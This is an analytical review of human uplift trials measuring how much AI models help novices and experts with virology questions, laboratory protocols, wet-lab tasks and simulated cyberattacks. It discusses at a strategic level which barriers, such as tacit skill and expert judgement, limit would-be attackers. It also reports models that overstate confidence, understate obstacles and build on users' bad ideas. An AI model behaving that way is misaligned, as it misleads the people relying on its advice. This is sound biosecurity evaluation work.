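Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much. Zhang and colleagues note that by 2025 a leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, even within their own specialisms. In September 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, its account of the model's abilities, risks and tests. The model scored 0.58 on an updated version of the test, where experts average 0.221.

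### A trial with 57 novices

A model's high score doesn't show that a person who knows little biology can make use of the model. To test whether novices can, Zhang and colleagues gave them questions and tasks from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through about 200 written questions over two months. They alternated between an AI arm and an internet-only arm, so differences in ability between people largely cancelled out. The 47 programmers each worked in only one arm and usually did a single long task, with about 15 people per task. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most of the written questions to 13 hours for the longest virology task. Participants in the AI arm could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

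After adjustment for differences between people and questions, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it. The paper's headline describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, or about 12 percentage points.

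Participants also entered their best guess every half hour. On most benchmarks, scores in the AI arm kept rising while those in the control arm stayed largely flat. A 30-minute trial would therefore have measured less uplift, which is one reason to distrust short trials that find no uplift.

### Which components the AI supplied

The gains were large on questions that mix factual knowledge with troubleshooting. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with pathogens, novices scored 0.104 without AI and 0.413 with it, while experts without AI scored 0.310. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

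The troubleshooting scores are good evidence that AI can replace the knowledge needed to diagnose a well-described problem, but much weaker evidence that it can replace the judgement needed to notice one. Troubleshooting is a large part of what experienced scientists do, and whoever writes a troubleshooting question has already exercised some of their domain judgement by stating that something has gone wrong, describing the relevant circumstances and listing possible answers. A novice working alone would have to notice the problem and know which details to report.

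Experts still outscored novices with AI, 0.325 to 0.253, on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers common laboratory techniques and calculations. The best model working alone scored well above the experts, so the novices got only part of the benefit AI could offer.

The coding tasks provide some evidence about code fluency. On one task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, the average score rose from 0.167 without AI to 0.778 with it, the largest gain in the trial. Everyone who attempted it could already program in Python, so the main obstacle can't have been a lack of basic coding ability. AI may have written better programs than the participants could, or explained what the program needed to do. A control participant on another task from this benchmark described watching an entire video course to understand a standard piece of biology software, which fits the second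 explanation. Both arms scored zero on that task, so its scores can't show whether AI helped.

AI gave no measurable benefit on the long virology task, perhaps because both arms already had the key scientific paper. The AI itself was not given the paper, however, and had to find suitable literature. Results also varied across the task's six parts. The AI arm did better on one, the control arm did better on three, and they tied on another. With only about 15 participants in total, these differences could easily have arisen by chance.

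Zhang and colleagues think AI is more likely to have helped on the other benchmarks by correcting errors than by explaining or searching, because major corrections became more common with AI (by an estimated 37 percentage points) while independent research and independent explanation hardly changed. If they are right, AI supplied some judgement as well as facts.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers count research as "independent" only if it was done without AI, and explanation only if it was the participant's own reasoning, so neither measure would rise if the AI did the searching and explaining. Explanations of biological mechanisms did become more common, by about 21 points. The 37-point estimate is also hard to reconcile with a simpler count from the same data: only 17 per cent of participants with AI ever made a major correction, compared with 10 per cent without. The researchers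 warn against using those counts to compare the groups, but the difference between the two results suggests that the estimate depends heavily on their statistical adjustments. Error correction remains a reasonable hypothesis, and a trial could test it by planting mistakes in a draft and recording who finds them.

### What the novices' missing judgement cost

The table compares novices using AI with AI working alone.

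| Benchmark | Novices with AI | AI alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 (best model) | −0.239 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 (best model) | −0.183 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | +0.002 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | +0.067 |

On the molecular biology test, someone who copied the best model's answer to every question would have scored almost twice as much as the average novice with AI. The gap somewhat overstates how much poor judgement lowered novices' scores, because nobody knew in advance which model would do best, and participants spread their messages over many models, some weaker than others.

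But according to Zhang and colleagues, 83 per cent of the novices with AI tried to verify its output rather than simply copying it, and 52 per cent expressed uncertainty about which model to believe. One participant found that Claude and Gemini disagreed about a practical detail and had to look elsewhere to settle it. Checking helps only if people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Otherwise, it gives them more chances to reject good advice. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher.

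Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Those with AI who said they were 100 per cent confident scored only about 0.45 on average, compared with about 0.35 for equally confident control participants. AI therefore improved people's sense of when they were right but left them far too confident.

On test questions, a novice can largely make up for missing judgement by trusting the model, because it is right more often than the novice is and a wrong answer affects only one question. But one undetected mistake can ruin a long plan, and someone who trusts the model completely will carry every mistake into later steps.

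### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists, none with expertise in biological weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol in virology. Six had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. In five further runs, Mythos Preview worked alone as an agent. Graders used a 96-point scale and also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

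The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. A literature review reports average scores of 0.64 and 0.37 and counts 33 biologists, but that count wrongly includes five runs in which no person took part. There were 28 biologists, and the comparison between 0.64 and 0.37 would involve only 18 of them. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives the control score as 0.27, not 0.37. Anthropic's chart includes two control groups from different trials, which may explain the discrepancy. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

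For a threat model, critical failures matter more than the average score, because a plan with a respectable average can still be certain to fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two, so none would have worked as written.

If the 18 possible critical failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 4.3 per protocol would mean a 76 per cent chance of avoiding each one and a less than 1 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, but at 1.8 only about 15 per cent of protocols would have no critical failure. For half of them to have none, the average would need to fall to about 0.7. These figures are only a rough guide because real mistakes tend to cluster in the weaker plans, but they show why fairly small improvements in reliability could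 eventually make a large difference.

A doctorate in another area of biology did not give people the judgement to find the mistakes that Mythos Preview left. Working alone, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it, and its protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of theirs. The agent had extra tools and there were only five runs, so it may not really be better than the biologists who used the model. Still, the result resembles what happened with novices.

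Anthropic had over a dozen experts in fields such as virology and biosecurity work with the model on attack scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The experts could consistently put together largely feasible scenarios. By contrast, when ten PhD-level biologists without that specialist background attempted a similar exercise, graders found no plan that the model had greatly improved and that was also likely to succeed.

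Several of the experts concluded that the model helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One of them suggested that this impression might arise because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. Both explanations could be true, and user ratings can't distinguish between them. The experts' complaints were mostly about judgement. The model tended to choose complicated approaches over simple ones, presented speculation as confidently as established fact, and developed users' bad ideas instead of challenging them.

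AI therefore seems to add speed and breadth for people who already have the knowledge, which can still be dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

### Generalists against specialists

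By September 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defined a model as crossing that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

One test compared specialists and generalists directly on a defensive task. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a plant pathology specialist, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

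Unlike Zhang and colleagues' trial, the exercise measured the gap between specialists and generalists when both have AI, and the gap was small. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, agree that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. However, no team worked without AI, so we don't know how large the gap would have been otherwise. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task impossible without the model, which suggests that unaided specialists might also have struggled. The exercise also had only five teams, and the language-model experts removed an obstacle that most users would face.

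The specialists' one remaining advantage was that they spotted technical problems the model had missed, including a conflict between two parts of a proposed solution. Anthropic saw the same thing in its other tests of Mythos 5.1. The model gave optimistic plans and understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it, then readily revised the plans. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while other users carried them forward.

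The model could often correct a mistake once someone questioned it, so the bottleneck was whether the user knew enough to question it, which is more specific than "lack of judgement". That may take much less knowledge than an expert has. A user might also partly replace that knowledge by routinely asking the model to criticise its own work, but Anthropic's results do not settle how well that would work.

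Later models still have this weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in this area and did not improve on several of Mythos 5.1's shortcomings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from two scenarios with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one scenario and fourteen in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

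Those are opinions about time saved, which nobody measured directly, but they fit the earlier evidence that AI can do much of the reading and analysis. The ratings of the plans were far less impressive. The best report came from a team of subject specialists, and no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research with only shallow relevance and exaggerating the novelty of small changes. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably stays below the threshold, but doubts that this kind of testing would give warning before a model overcame these failures.

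### Objections to the trials

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, objects that 17 per cent accuracy is still low, however large the multiple sounds. One answer is that the questions are very hard, even for experts. On several of the tests, participants had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. Zhang and colleagues also measured partly correct answers, and the AI arm did better on those at every checkpoint. These points support the finding that AI helped, but they don't show that a novice who is wrong on most questions is competent to carry out a difficult project. The score that a real project would require is unknown.

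The groups were also small. Ten people answered all of Zhang and colleagues' written questions, and asking them more questions does not make the sample more representative. The researchers point out that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants. They also acknowledge that participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their expectations. Participants could stop if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check, and most of those answering written questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for doing well. Some of the control group's low scores may therefore reflect people giving up early. If so, part of the measured uplift comes from AI users persisting longer, and a highly motivated attacker without AI would do better than these controls did.

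*Novice Uplift?* also objects that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger safeguards. This is a fair criticism of one of the trial's most striking claims, that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, because people who met no safeguard would have had no difficulty to report. It matters less for the findings about expertise, because harmless and harmful laboratory work require much of the same knowledge.

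The most important limitation is that answering questions and writing plans are not the same as doing the work. Zhang and colleagues call the transfer of their results to a physical laboratory "an urgent open question", and Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares Zhang and colleagues' results with those of the Active Site laboratory trial and concludes that AI is breaking down cognitive barriers faster than physical ones. The comparison cannot establish how fast either kind of barrier is falling, because the trials used different tasks and scores and neither measured change over time. The article also raises a case neither trial covers, in which a novice plans the work with AI and hands it to trained staff or an automated laboratory. The novice's lack of hands-on skill would then matter much less, but mistakes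 left in the plan would matter more.

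## Biology in the laboratory: hands-on skill and wrong advice

Few studies have tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work rather than just describe it. The largest, run by Active Site in 2025, found no clear benefit overall. Some readers concluded that the participants lacked hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. But in November 2026, researchers who reviewed the participants' notebooks reported that many of those with AI had made mistakes in a step that needed only a computer.

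### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. The table shows how many passed each day of the three-day procedure on their first attempt.

| Day | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
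| 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

Three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. One more person in each arm finished on a second attempt, bringing the AI arm to four. The paper reports a control total of three, but its counts add up to two.

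Help from staff makes the result harder to interpret. An expert stepped in when participants got stuck and could help AI users write another prompt, so the AI arm's results may partly reflect the expert's skill at prompting. Participants also complained that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed their work. An experienced person could have skimmed for the few details that mattered, but a novice doesn't know which details those are.

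*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot by a University of Virginia researcher who had trained in a wet lab, argues that the bottleneck in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. Some of its examples of skill, such as knowing which setting to choose on an instrument or what to do when the expected bacteria fail to grow, could be written down, so a good enough model might supply them. A steady hand can't be written down, and the pilot was too small to tell which kind of skill its participants lacked.

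### Active Site's results, task by task

None of the participants in Active Site's trial had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques, although half came from biological fields. For each task, they received a goal but no procedure. They could make as many attempts as they liked over the eight weeks, but could not ask anyone for technical help or study the subject outside the sessions.

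There were five tasks. The first was a warm-up, the next three made up the core sequence, and the last was an extension. Active Site gives these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of a genetic molecule | 10% | 7% |
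| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one on the cell task came close. Hong and colleagues also found that the AI arm succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average, and that its successful participants typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent passed with AI and 63 per cent without, a significant difference. This result deserves some caution, because it was one of several comparisons and people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which arm they were in. But the speed of progress and the success rate both favoured the AI arm.

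The AI arm may have done better on the virus task partly because it did better on the cell task, which participants had to complete before they could attempt the virus. Among those who completed the cell task, 14 of 53 in the AI arm (26 per cent) and 9 of 42 in the control arm (21 per cent) produced the virus. That relative gap is smaller than the one among all participants, where the rates were 18 and 12 per cent.

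Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They assumed that AI's effects on similar tasks are related, so a clearer result on one task helps to estimate the others. The model estimates that the success rate on a typical task of this kind is 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI raises the rate. For the core sequence, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32 because the better results on other tasks raise it.

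The researchers chose this analysis after the trial ended, so it carries less weight than the main result. It makes a very large effect unlikely, but a smaller effect that would still matter remains plausible. The upper end of the model's interval for the core sequence is 2.35, which would raise completion from about 7 per cent to about 15 per cent.

The AI arm led at 21 of the 22 monitored steps (16 of 17 in Active Site's shorter summary), but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the comparisons are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry forward. A model that accounts for how far each person got gives a probability of 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people to progress. The only step where the AI arm did not lead was the last one in the DNA task, which required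 participants to make two DNA constructs with no disallowed errors. Twenty-two people with AI and 18 without made at least one construct that was correct or nearly so, but only 12 with AI and 14 without made both perfectly.

### What did and did not predict success

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped some people more than others, but could do this only for the cell task because too few people succeeded at the later ones. They found no significant difference in AI's effect between people with more and less biology experience (P = 0.27). People with more experience had slightly better odds of success in the control arm and slightly worse odds in the AI arm. This pattern is what one would expect if AI substituted for experience, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the opposite could be true.

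The trial was also poorly suited to detecting such an effect because its participants had little experience. They averaged about 5 points out of 30 on the experience survey, and about half a point out of 6 on the part about cells. Comparing slightly experienced novices with inexperienced ones can't show whether AI replaces the skill of someone who has spent years in a laboratory.

Unlike nonverbal reasoning, prior biology experience made almost no difference to the odds of passing the cell task. People who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at others. If success at the DNA and virus tasks had been unrelated, about two people in each arm would have completed both, but five controls and four AI users did. Part of this clustering comes from people who dropped out, since they were counted as failing every task they had not completed. Still, the results suggest that a general ability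 to work things out mattered more than the little laboratory experience these novices had.

Heavier use of AI did not predict success. Use over the whole trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). People who used the models more had somewhat better odds at the cell task, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73 times the odds, which includes both harm and a substantial benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit. People who uploaded more photographs were no more successful, although photographs are the most obvious way to get AI help with judging something by eye.

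Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This is partly because the survey split AI across models from three companies, while YouTube is one website. Over time, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. These opinions suggest that text did not fully replace seeing the work done, though they don't measure what helped.

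### The case for hands-on skill as the barrier

Hong and colleagues offered two explanations for why AI scored high on biology tests but had only a modest effect in the laboratory. The first was poor elicitation. The second was that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a culture free of contamination or recognise healthy cells by sight, which a demonstration may convey better than text. The popularity of YouTube fits the second explanation. So does the fact that AI helped people start tasks and get through the early steps, which mostly involve finding out what to do, but did not clearly help them finish.

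In a survey accompanying the trial, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had predicted that 12 per cent of controls and 27 per cent of AI users would complete the core tasks. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the actual figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. The forecasters also expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold uplift.

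How long the lower estimates should stand depends on why AI helped the participants so little. The estimates might hold for years if the participants lacked hands-on skill, but only until AI's advice improves if the problem was bad advice.

Two of the trial's results fit badly with the idea that hands-on skill was the main barrier. Biologists usually learn to keep cells alive from a mentor, so the researchers expected this task to be difficult. Yet more than half of the controls managed it with no teacher and no AI, and AI seems to have helped more there than on any other core task. The DNA task, where AI users did no better than controls, depends much more on reasoning from data. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often recommended the wrong materials for it. AI users first requested materials sooner than controls did, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

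### What the notebooks showed

After the trial, METR asked how anyone could go through hundreds of pages to find where the models gave wrong advice. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND attempted this for the DNA task. Rodriguez and colleagues reconstructed what participants did from the trial's records, the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

Before any laboratory work, participants chose on a computer which DNA pieces to use from a collection and how to join them. The researchers focused on these choices, which required knowledge, judgement and some use of software, but no manual skill. They expected that a model with enough context would make the right choices.

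Their counts for the 77 people in the AI arm make it possible to work out a pass rate for each stage:

| Stage | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 of 77 | 78% |
| Used the right parts | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 of 33 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 of 29 | 41% |

The original coding counted a request as correct if it included the right parts, regardless of what else it listed. This gave a pass rate of 93 per cent (56 of 60) at the selection stage. The new counts are based on the parts each person used in their final attempt.

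The change moves most of the failures to an earlier stage. Of the 65 people in the AI arm who did not complete the task, 17 never requested materials, 31 used the wrong parts or method, and 17 failed after getting both right. The original coding put 44 of the 65 in that last group, which made the laboratory work look like by far the largest obstacle.

Hands-on work still has the lowest pass rate in the table, at 41 per cent. More people failed at the computer steps, partly because everyone who requested materials had to attempt them, whereas only 29 people reached the laboratory work with a plan that could succeed. Both stages were serious obstacles, but a better chatbot could help most directly with the computer steps.

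The 41 per cent may be too high for the whole arm, because people who chose badly may also have been worse at lab work. It is also based on only 29 people, so the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 26 to 59 per cent.

But failing this last stage did not always mean failing at the manual work. Passing required two perfect constructs, and ten people in the AI arm fell short of that but made at least one that was correct or nearly correct. The published totals don't show how many of those ten were among the 17 who failed this stage. Some of the 17 may also have followed poor advice during the laboratory work, so a lack of hands-on skill may not explain all their failures.

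Judging people by their final attempt can also misidentify why they failed. Someone might have started with the right parts, made a manual mistake, wrongly blamed the parts and switched to others. The recoding would count this person as failing at selection, although they chose the wrong parts only after misdiagnosing a manual mistake. We don't know how often this happened, and finding out would require tracing every attempt from the first.

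The counts also don't show whose mistake each failure was. In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, but a participant could also have asked a vague question, left out necessary data or ignored a correct answer.

The counts cover only the AI arm, so they show where AI users failed but not how much AI helped. To measure AI's effect on selection, researchers would need to recode the internet arm's notebooks in the same way. The earlier finding that both arms requested correct materials at similar rates can't answer this question, because it relied on the coding that proved too generous. Controls may have chosen wrongly even more often, in which case AI helped at this stage despite its errors. They may also have chosen better, since 14 of the 76 controls completed the task compared with 12 of the 77 AI users. The reanalysis doesn't change the trial's main result, but it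 undermines the explanation that AI had supplied the necessary knowledge and only hands-on skill was missing.

### Would newer models give better advice?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because people who don't know a subject tend to leave out details that a model needs. A model that answers a poor question correctly replaces some of the user's prompting skill as well as some of their biological knowledge.

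This evidence shows how good the advice is, but not what people would achieve with it. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded only that future trials could find greater uplift, and in November 2026 they still described laboratory trials with newer models as future work. Biologists have used 2026 models in Anthropic's planning exercises, but those exercises ended with a written document. The best evidence on novices in the laboratory therefore still comes from models more than a year old.

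Other tests also suggest, to some extent, that models have improved at the computer part of DNA work. *LABBench2* (2026), a set of biology research tasks released in April, reports that models now score above human level on an older set of questions about assembling DNA, though it cautions that the human scores are an imperfect comparison. Its new tasks require a complete design, including every component and step, that software can check.

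*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) found that leading models can handle many of the individual operations but do not yet reliably combine them into a complete plan that would work. The failed plans read as complete and well reasoned, and they rarely lacked basic knowledge. Only someone who already knew what the experiment required would have seen the mistakes. The paper suggests that systems could catch many of these mistakes by making the checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely, and says that plans need expert review until systems do so reliably.

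These findings are compatible with those of Rodriguez and colleagues. Active Site had simplified its DNA task, and the selection step was only a small part of a full design. A 2026 model could give a novice the right answer to that step and still leave an error the novice would not notice in a longer plan. Better advice would therefore probably have helped Active Site's participants more than it would help someone designing a whole project.

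Models also have trouble deciding what to do after an experiment produces a result. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a separate test from the company Gamow Labs, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked for the next step. The two best agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which the researchers had based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

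A sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's own may have lost marks, so 41 per cent may understate the share of good decisions. The effect of the hints is more informative. An expert could easily supply such a hint, while a novice would not know one was needed.

Laboratory evidence is also usually messier than test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, noted that daily work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built from the figures in scientific papers may miss this, since researchers select those figures. A novice with a cloudy flask and a blurred photograph needs help with evidence that tends not to be published.

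### Does a lack of tacit knowledge still protect?

The reanalysis bears on a wider dispute about how far defenders can rely on attackers' inexperience. Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, argue that basic laboratory skills are a weak barrier because good instructions are widely available, people become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Like the iGEM contest, the degrees are weak evidence of how long it takes to learn these skills without a teacher.

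Active Site's trial comes closer to measuring this. In the warm-up task, which tested accuracy with tiny volumes of liquid, half of the controls passed within about three days and half of the AI users within about two, all without a teacher. This is faster than the weeks that Jia and colleagues estimate for learning manual techniques without supervision, though the task covered only one technique, gave a clear score and allowed repeated attempts. About a fifth of participants never passed. The cell task, which involved following a procedure over many days, took longer. Half of the AI users succeeded within about 31 days and half of the controls within about 45, including some time waiting for cells to grow. These figures fit the estimate of weeks to months for learning to carry out a workflow.

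The controls' results on the whole core sequence also count against treating inexperience as a dependable barrier. Only five of 76 people with almost no laboratory experience (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks in eight weeks of half-days, but they did so using nothing more advanced than a search engine and videos.

However, there are good reasons not to apply that rate to a real attack. Hong and colleagues point out that their participants had a stocked laboratory and attempted the stages as separate tasks instead of carrying one product through all of them. The virus was harmless and relatively simple to make. The researchers warn against concluding that the participants could have completed an entire project without more expertise or resources. Some conditions made the work harder than it might be outside a trial, since participants could not study at home, ask a knowledgeable person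 or continue after eight weeks. But a real project would also include stages that no one in the trial attempted.

The historical case for tacit knowledge is strongest for those additional stages. The Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that Ouagrham-Gormley studied had trouble adapting a process to local equipment and conditions, not with basic manual technique. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but don't think the simplest route to harm requires it.

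*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, takes a position closer to Ouagrham-Gormley's. It finds that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers for non-experts, and describes the evidence on AI's help with laboratory tasks as mixed. The reanalysis, which appeared after the review, gives a reason to separate the two barriers. In Active Site's trial, many novices had acquired useful manual skills by the end, and a large share of the AI users' failures on the DNA task came from wrong decisions that they or the AI made at a computer.

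Current evidence suggests that a lack of basic manual skill slows novices down and stops some of them, but it is an unreliable barrier against someone with a laboratory and a few months to practise. A lack of expert judgement is a stronger barrier to any project that involves adapting a procedure or diagnosing an unfamiliar failure. Better models are more likely to erode this second barrier, because much of that judgement is knowledge that people could put into words. A trial could help to separate the two by giving a random half of each arm a correct design for the DNA task. If most of those people succeeded, the main obstacle would have been the choices made at the computer. If most still failed, the case that hands-on skill is the main obstacle would be much stronger than it is now.

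## Cyber trials with human participants

Attacking a computer system takes almost no manual skill, so cyber trials avoid one of the main difficulties of interpreting laboratory trials. Someone who fails at a simulated attack may have lacked knowledge, judgement, coding ability or skill with the tools, or may have given up, and a good enough AI could help with any of these. In four studies published in 2026, researchers watched people attempt such work. Chatbots from 2025 made little measurable difference to how well RAND's volunteers performed. Experienced security testers with an AI agent scored, on average, more than twice as high as those without one, though they still had to decide what was worth pursuing.

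### RAND's randomised trial

RAND ran its trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Some participants were novices and others had a technical background, sometimes in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI, using models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots. The three simulated attacks covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Each was a series of questions that followed an attack from start to finish. Participants had eight hours to answer.

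Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained more from AI than technical participants did on the easiest attack, but Aguirre and colleagues found that the gains in completion were generally not statistically significant.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, and comparing only people who finished can bias the result. If AI helped some slow participants finish within the eight-hour limit, their long times would raise the AI group's average, while equally slow people in the control group would run out of time and be excluded. The measured speed-up would then be smaller than the real one. With so few finishers, however, chance could easily have a larger effect than this bias.

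### Onboarding and execution uplift

Aguirre and colleagues interpret the novices' larger gains on the first questions as onboarding uplift, which gets a person started, rather than execution uplift, which improves their chances at every step. To answer a first question, a beginner has to understand the question, know which tool to open and get it to work. This takes elementary factual knowledge, tool use and the motivation to continue. Later steps are more likely to require domain judgement, such as telling a promising lead from a dead end, and code fluency, such as repairing a broken program. RAND's results therefore suggest that the chatbots of 2025 supplied the basics of a field but much less of the judgement needed to complete an attack.

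An invented example shows why the distinction between onboarding uplift and execution uplift matters for a threat model. Without AI, half of the participants pass the first question, and 80 per cent of those who reach each later question pass it. Onboarding uplift raises only the first pass rate, while execution uplift raises every pass rate by one-eighth.

| | First question | Each later question | Finish 5 questions | Finish 10 questions |
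|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 80% | 20% | 7% |
| Onboarding uplift | 90% | 80% | 37% | 12% |
| Execution uplift | 56% | 90% | 37% | 22% |

On a five-question attack, onboarding uplift and execution uplift each raise completion from 20 to 37 per cent, so the completion rate can't be used to distinguish them. On a ten-question attack, execution uplift adds about three times as many successes as onboarding uplift does. Onboarding uplift mainly increases the number of people who can manage a short attack, while execution uplift also makes long attacks practical.

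Pass rates for each question can help distinguish onboarding effects from execution effects, but they are also biased. The people whom AI gets past the first question are probably weaker than those who would have passed it anyway, so they lower the AI arm's pass rate on later questions. This could hide real execution uplift. RAND also had little data on the late questions of the harder attacks because few people reached them. Onboarding is a reasonable interpretation of the pattern, but the trial doesn't rule out a moderate execution effect.

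Based on this interpretation, Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers, that companies prepare for attackers who give up less easily, and that researchers concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly produce more successful attacks. Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent later solved all the same challenges, so the trial's findings about what stops people apply only to chatbots.

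### Reading unfamiliar code

RAND's attacks combined several components of expertise. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower skill, reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to find flaws and defenders to analyse malicious software. It depends mainly on domain judgement and the reading side of code fluency.

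The study had 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each participant examined two small programs written by the researchers, using AI for only one of them, and explained in writing how someone could access a protected file. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate". The design covers novices and experts, each with and without AI, which are the four groups the substitution test needs.

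Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98 per cent based on the unrounded figures. Experts' small improvement was not significant. Basque and colleagues conclude that AI narrowed the expertise gap and brought novices up to the experts' rate.

This is the best evidence from a cyber trial that AI can substitute for a skill, but it is weaker than the trial's conclusion suggests. The gain from AI was significant among novices and not among experts, which does not show that the two gains differed. There was also no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, but a trial with groups of 24 could easily miss a moderate difference.

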